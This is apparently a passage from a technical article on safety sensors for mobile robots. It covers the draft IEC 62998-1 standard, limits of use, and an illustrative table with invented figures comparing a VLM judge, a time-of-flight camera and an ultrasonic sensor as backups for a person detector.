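Sonair's hardware failure rate and the Augsburg miss rates measure different things, and a safety case needs both. The draft of IEC 62998-1, titled *Varnost strojev* in Slovenian ("Safety of machinery"; IEC, 2026), is intended to connect them. It covers any sensor that protects people, including radar, ultrasound and systems that classify objects.

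The draft defines a loss of detection capability as a failure to detect within the manufacturer's stated limits of use. An intact sensor that misses a worker because of darkness or fog has lost detection capability if the manufacturer claimed that it would work in those conditions. The draft also limits how often environmental interference may cause such a dangerous loss. These limits are calculated from how often people need the protection, because a sensor that must detect 25 people an hour has more chances to miss one than a sensor that must detect one a day.

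The definition lets the manufacturer exclude conditions in which the sensor performs poorly. If the manual excludes light below 100 lux, a missed detection at 50 lux falls outside the limits of use. The integrator then has to make sure that the robot never works in such light, or that it slows or stops when the light fades.

Under the draft, the integrator determines a combined sensor system's limits of use, detection capability, sensing zones, behavior under environmental influences, performance class and response time, and then verifies and validates the system. The draft also caps the performance class that two combined sensors can reach. Certificates for the individual sensors are therefore not enough for the combination. If one sensor covers the left of the robot and the other the right, the combination has a larger zone but no second layer in most of it. A system that waits for both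 sensors before deciding can respond no faster than the slower one.

None of this is in force yet as an international standard. The IEC circulated the draft in February 2026, and voting closed on May 1. The draft is marked "still under study and subject to change". Publication is planned for September 2027, and the standard would replace a 2019 technical specification. It doesn't cover evidence from long field use, so it would not settle how much the Augsburg system's three uneventful years should count.

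### Three designs for one mobile robot

The robot that brings housings to the bench has color cameras in its head and a person detector that misses 100 people in 10,000 encounters. Its designers are considering three ways to back the detector up:

- **Shared cameras:** a VLM judge examines the images from the same cameras.
- **A certified camera:** a time-of-flight camera beside them stops the robot for any object in its zone.
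- **Another kind of sensor:** a certified ultrasonic sensor in the same place does the same.

The table divides the 100 misses by cause and shows an estimate of how many each backup would also miss. All the figures are invented, and the judge's total is set to match the 32% in the earlier example.

| Why the detector misses the person | Misses | VLM judge | Time-of-flight camera | Ultrasonic sensor |
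|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual pose in clear view | 60 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden behind an object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Poor light or glare | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Dark clothing | 18 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | **32** | **20** | **15** |

The ultrasonic sensor does best here, but most of its remaining misses are due to its position. Moving the time-of-flight camera to the robot's hip, where it could measure beneath a shelf or past the edge of a rack, might reduce the hidden people it misses from 12 to 4 and its total misses to 12. It would then be a better backup than the ultrasonic sensor beside the head cameras. Moving the ultrasonic sensor to the hip would be better still, with 7 total misses.

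The ranking could change with the workplace. In a dark warehouse, poor light would cause far more of the misses, and the judge would be nearly useless for those. In a workshop full of hissing air hoses, the ultrasonic sensor might stop the robot so often that the time-of-flight camera would be the better choice.

The judge's one advantage is that it lets the robot approach a shelf without stopping. The other two need a protective zone that shrinks as the robot slows down, so that the robot can reach the shelf at a speed where contact is harmless. The robot's safety-rated speed measurement should set the size of the zone, because a camera that could shrink the zone could also remove the protection. At the shelf, the judge could still stop the robot if it detected a hand between the housing and the shelf, but it takes 3 s per answer and might be too late.

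The robot's own load may cause the worst blind spot. A crate 0.6 m wide, carried 0.4 m in front of a sensor on the robot's chest, hides a strip 3 m wide at 2 m from the sensor. Light and ultrasound can't pass through the crate, and radar can't either if the crate is full of steel housings. One sensor on each hip, below the crate, would restore most of the view.
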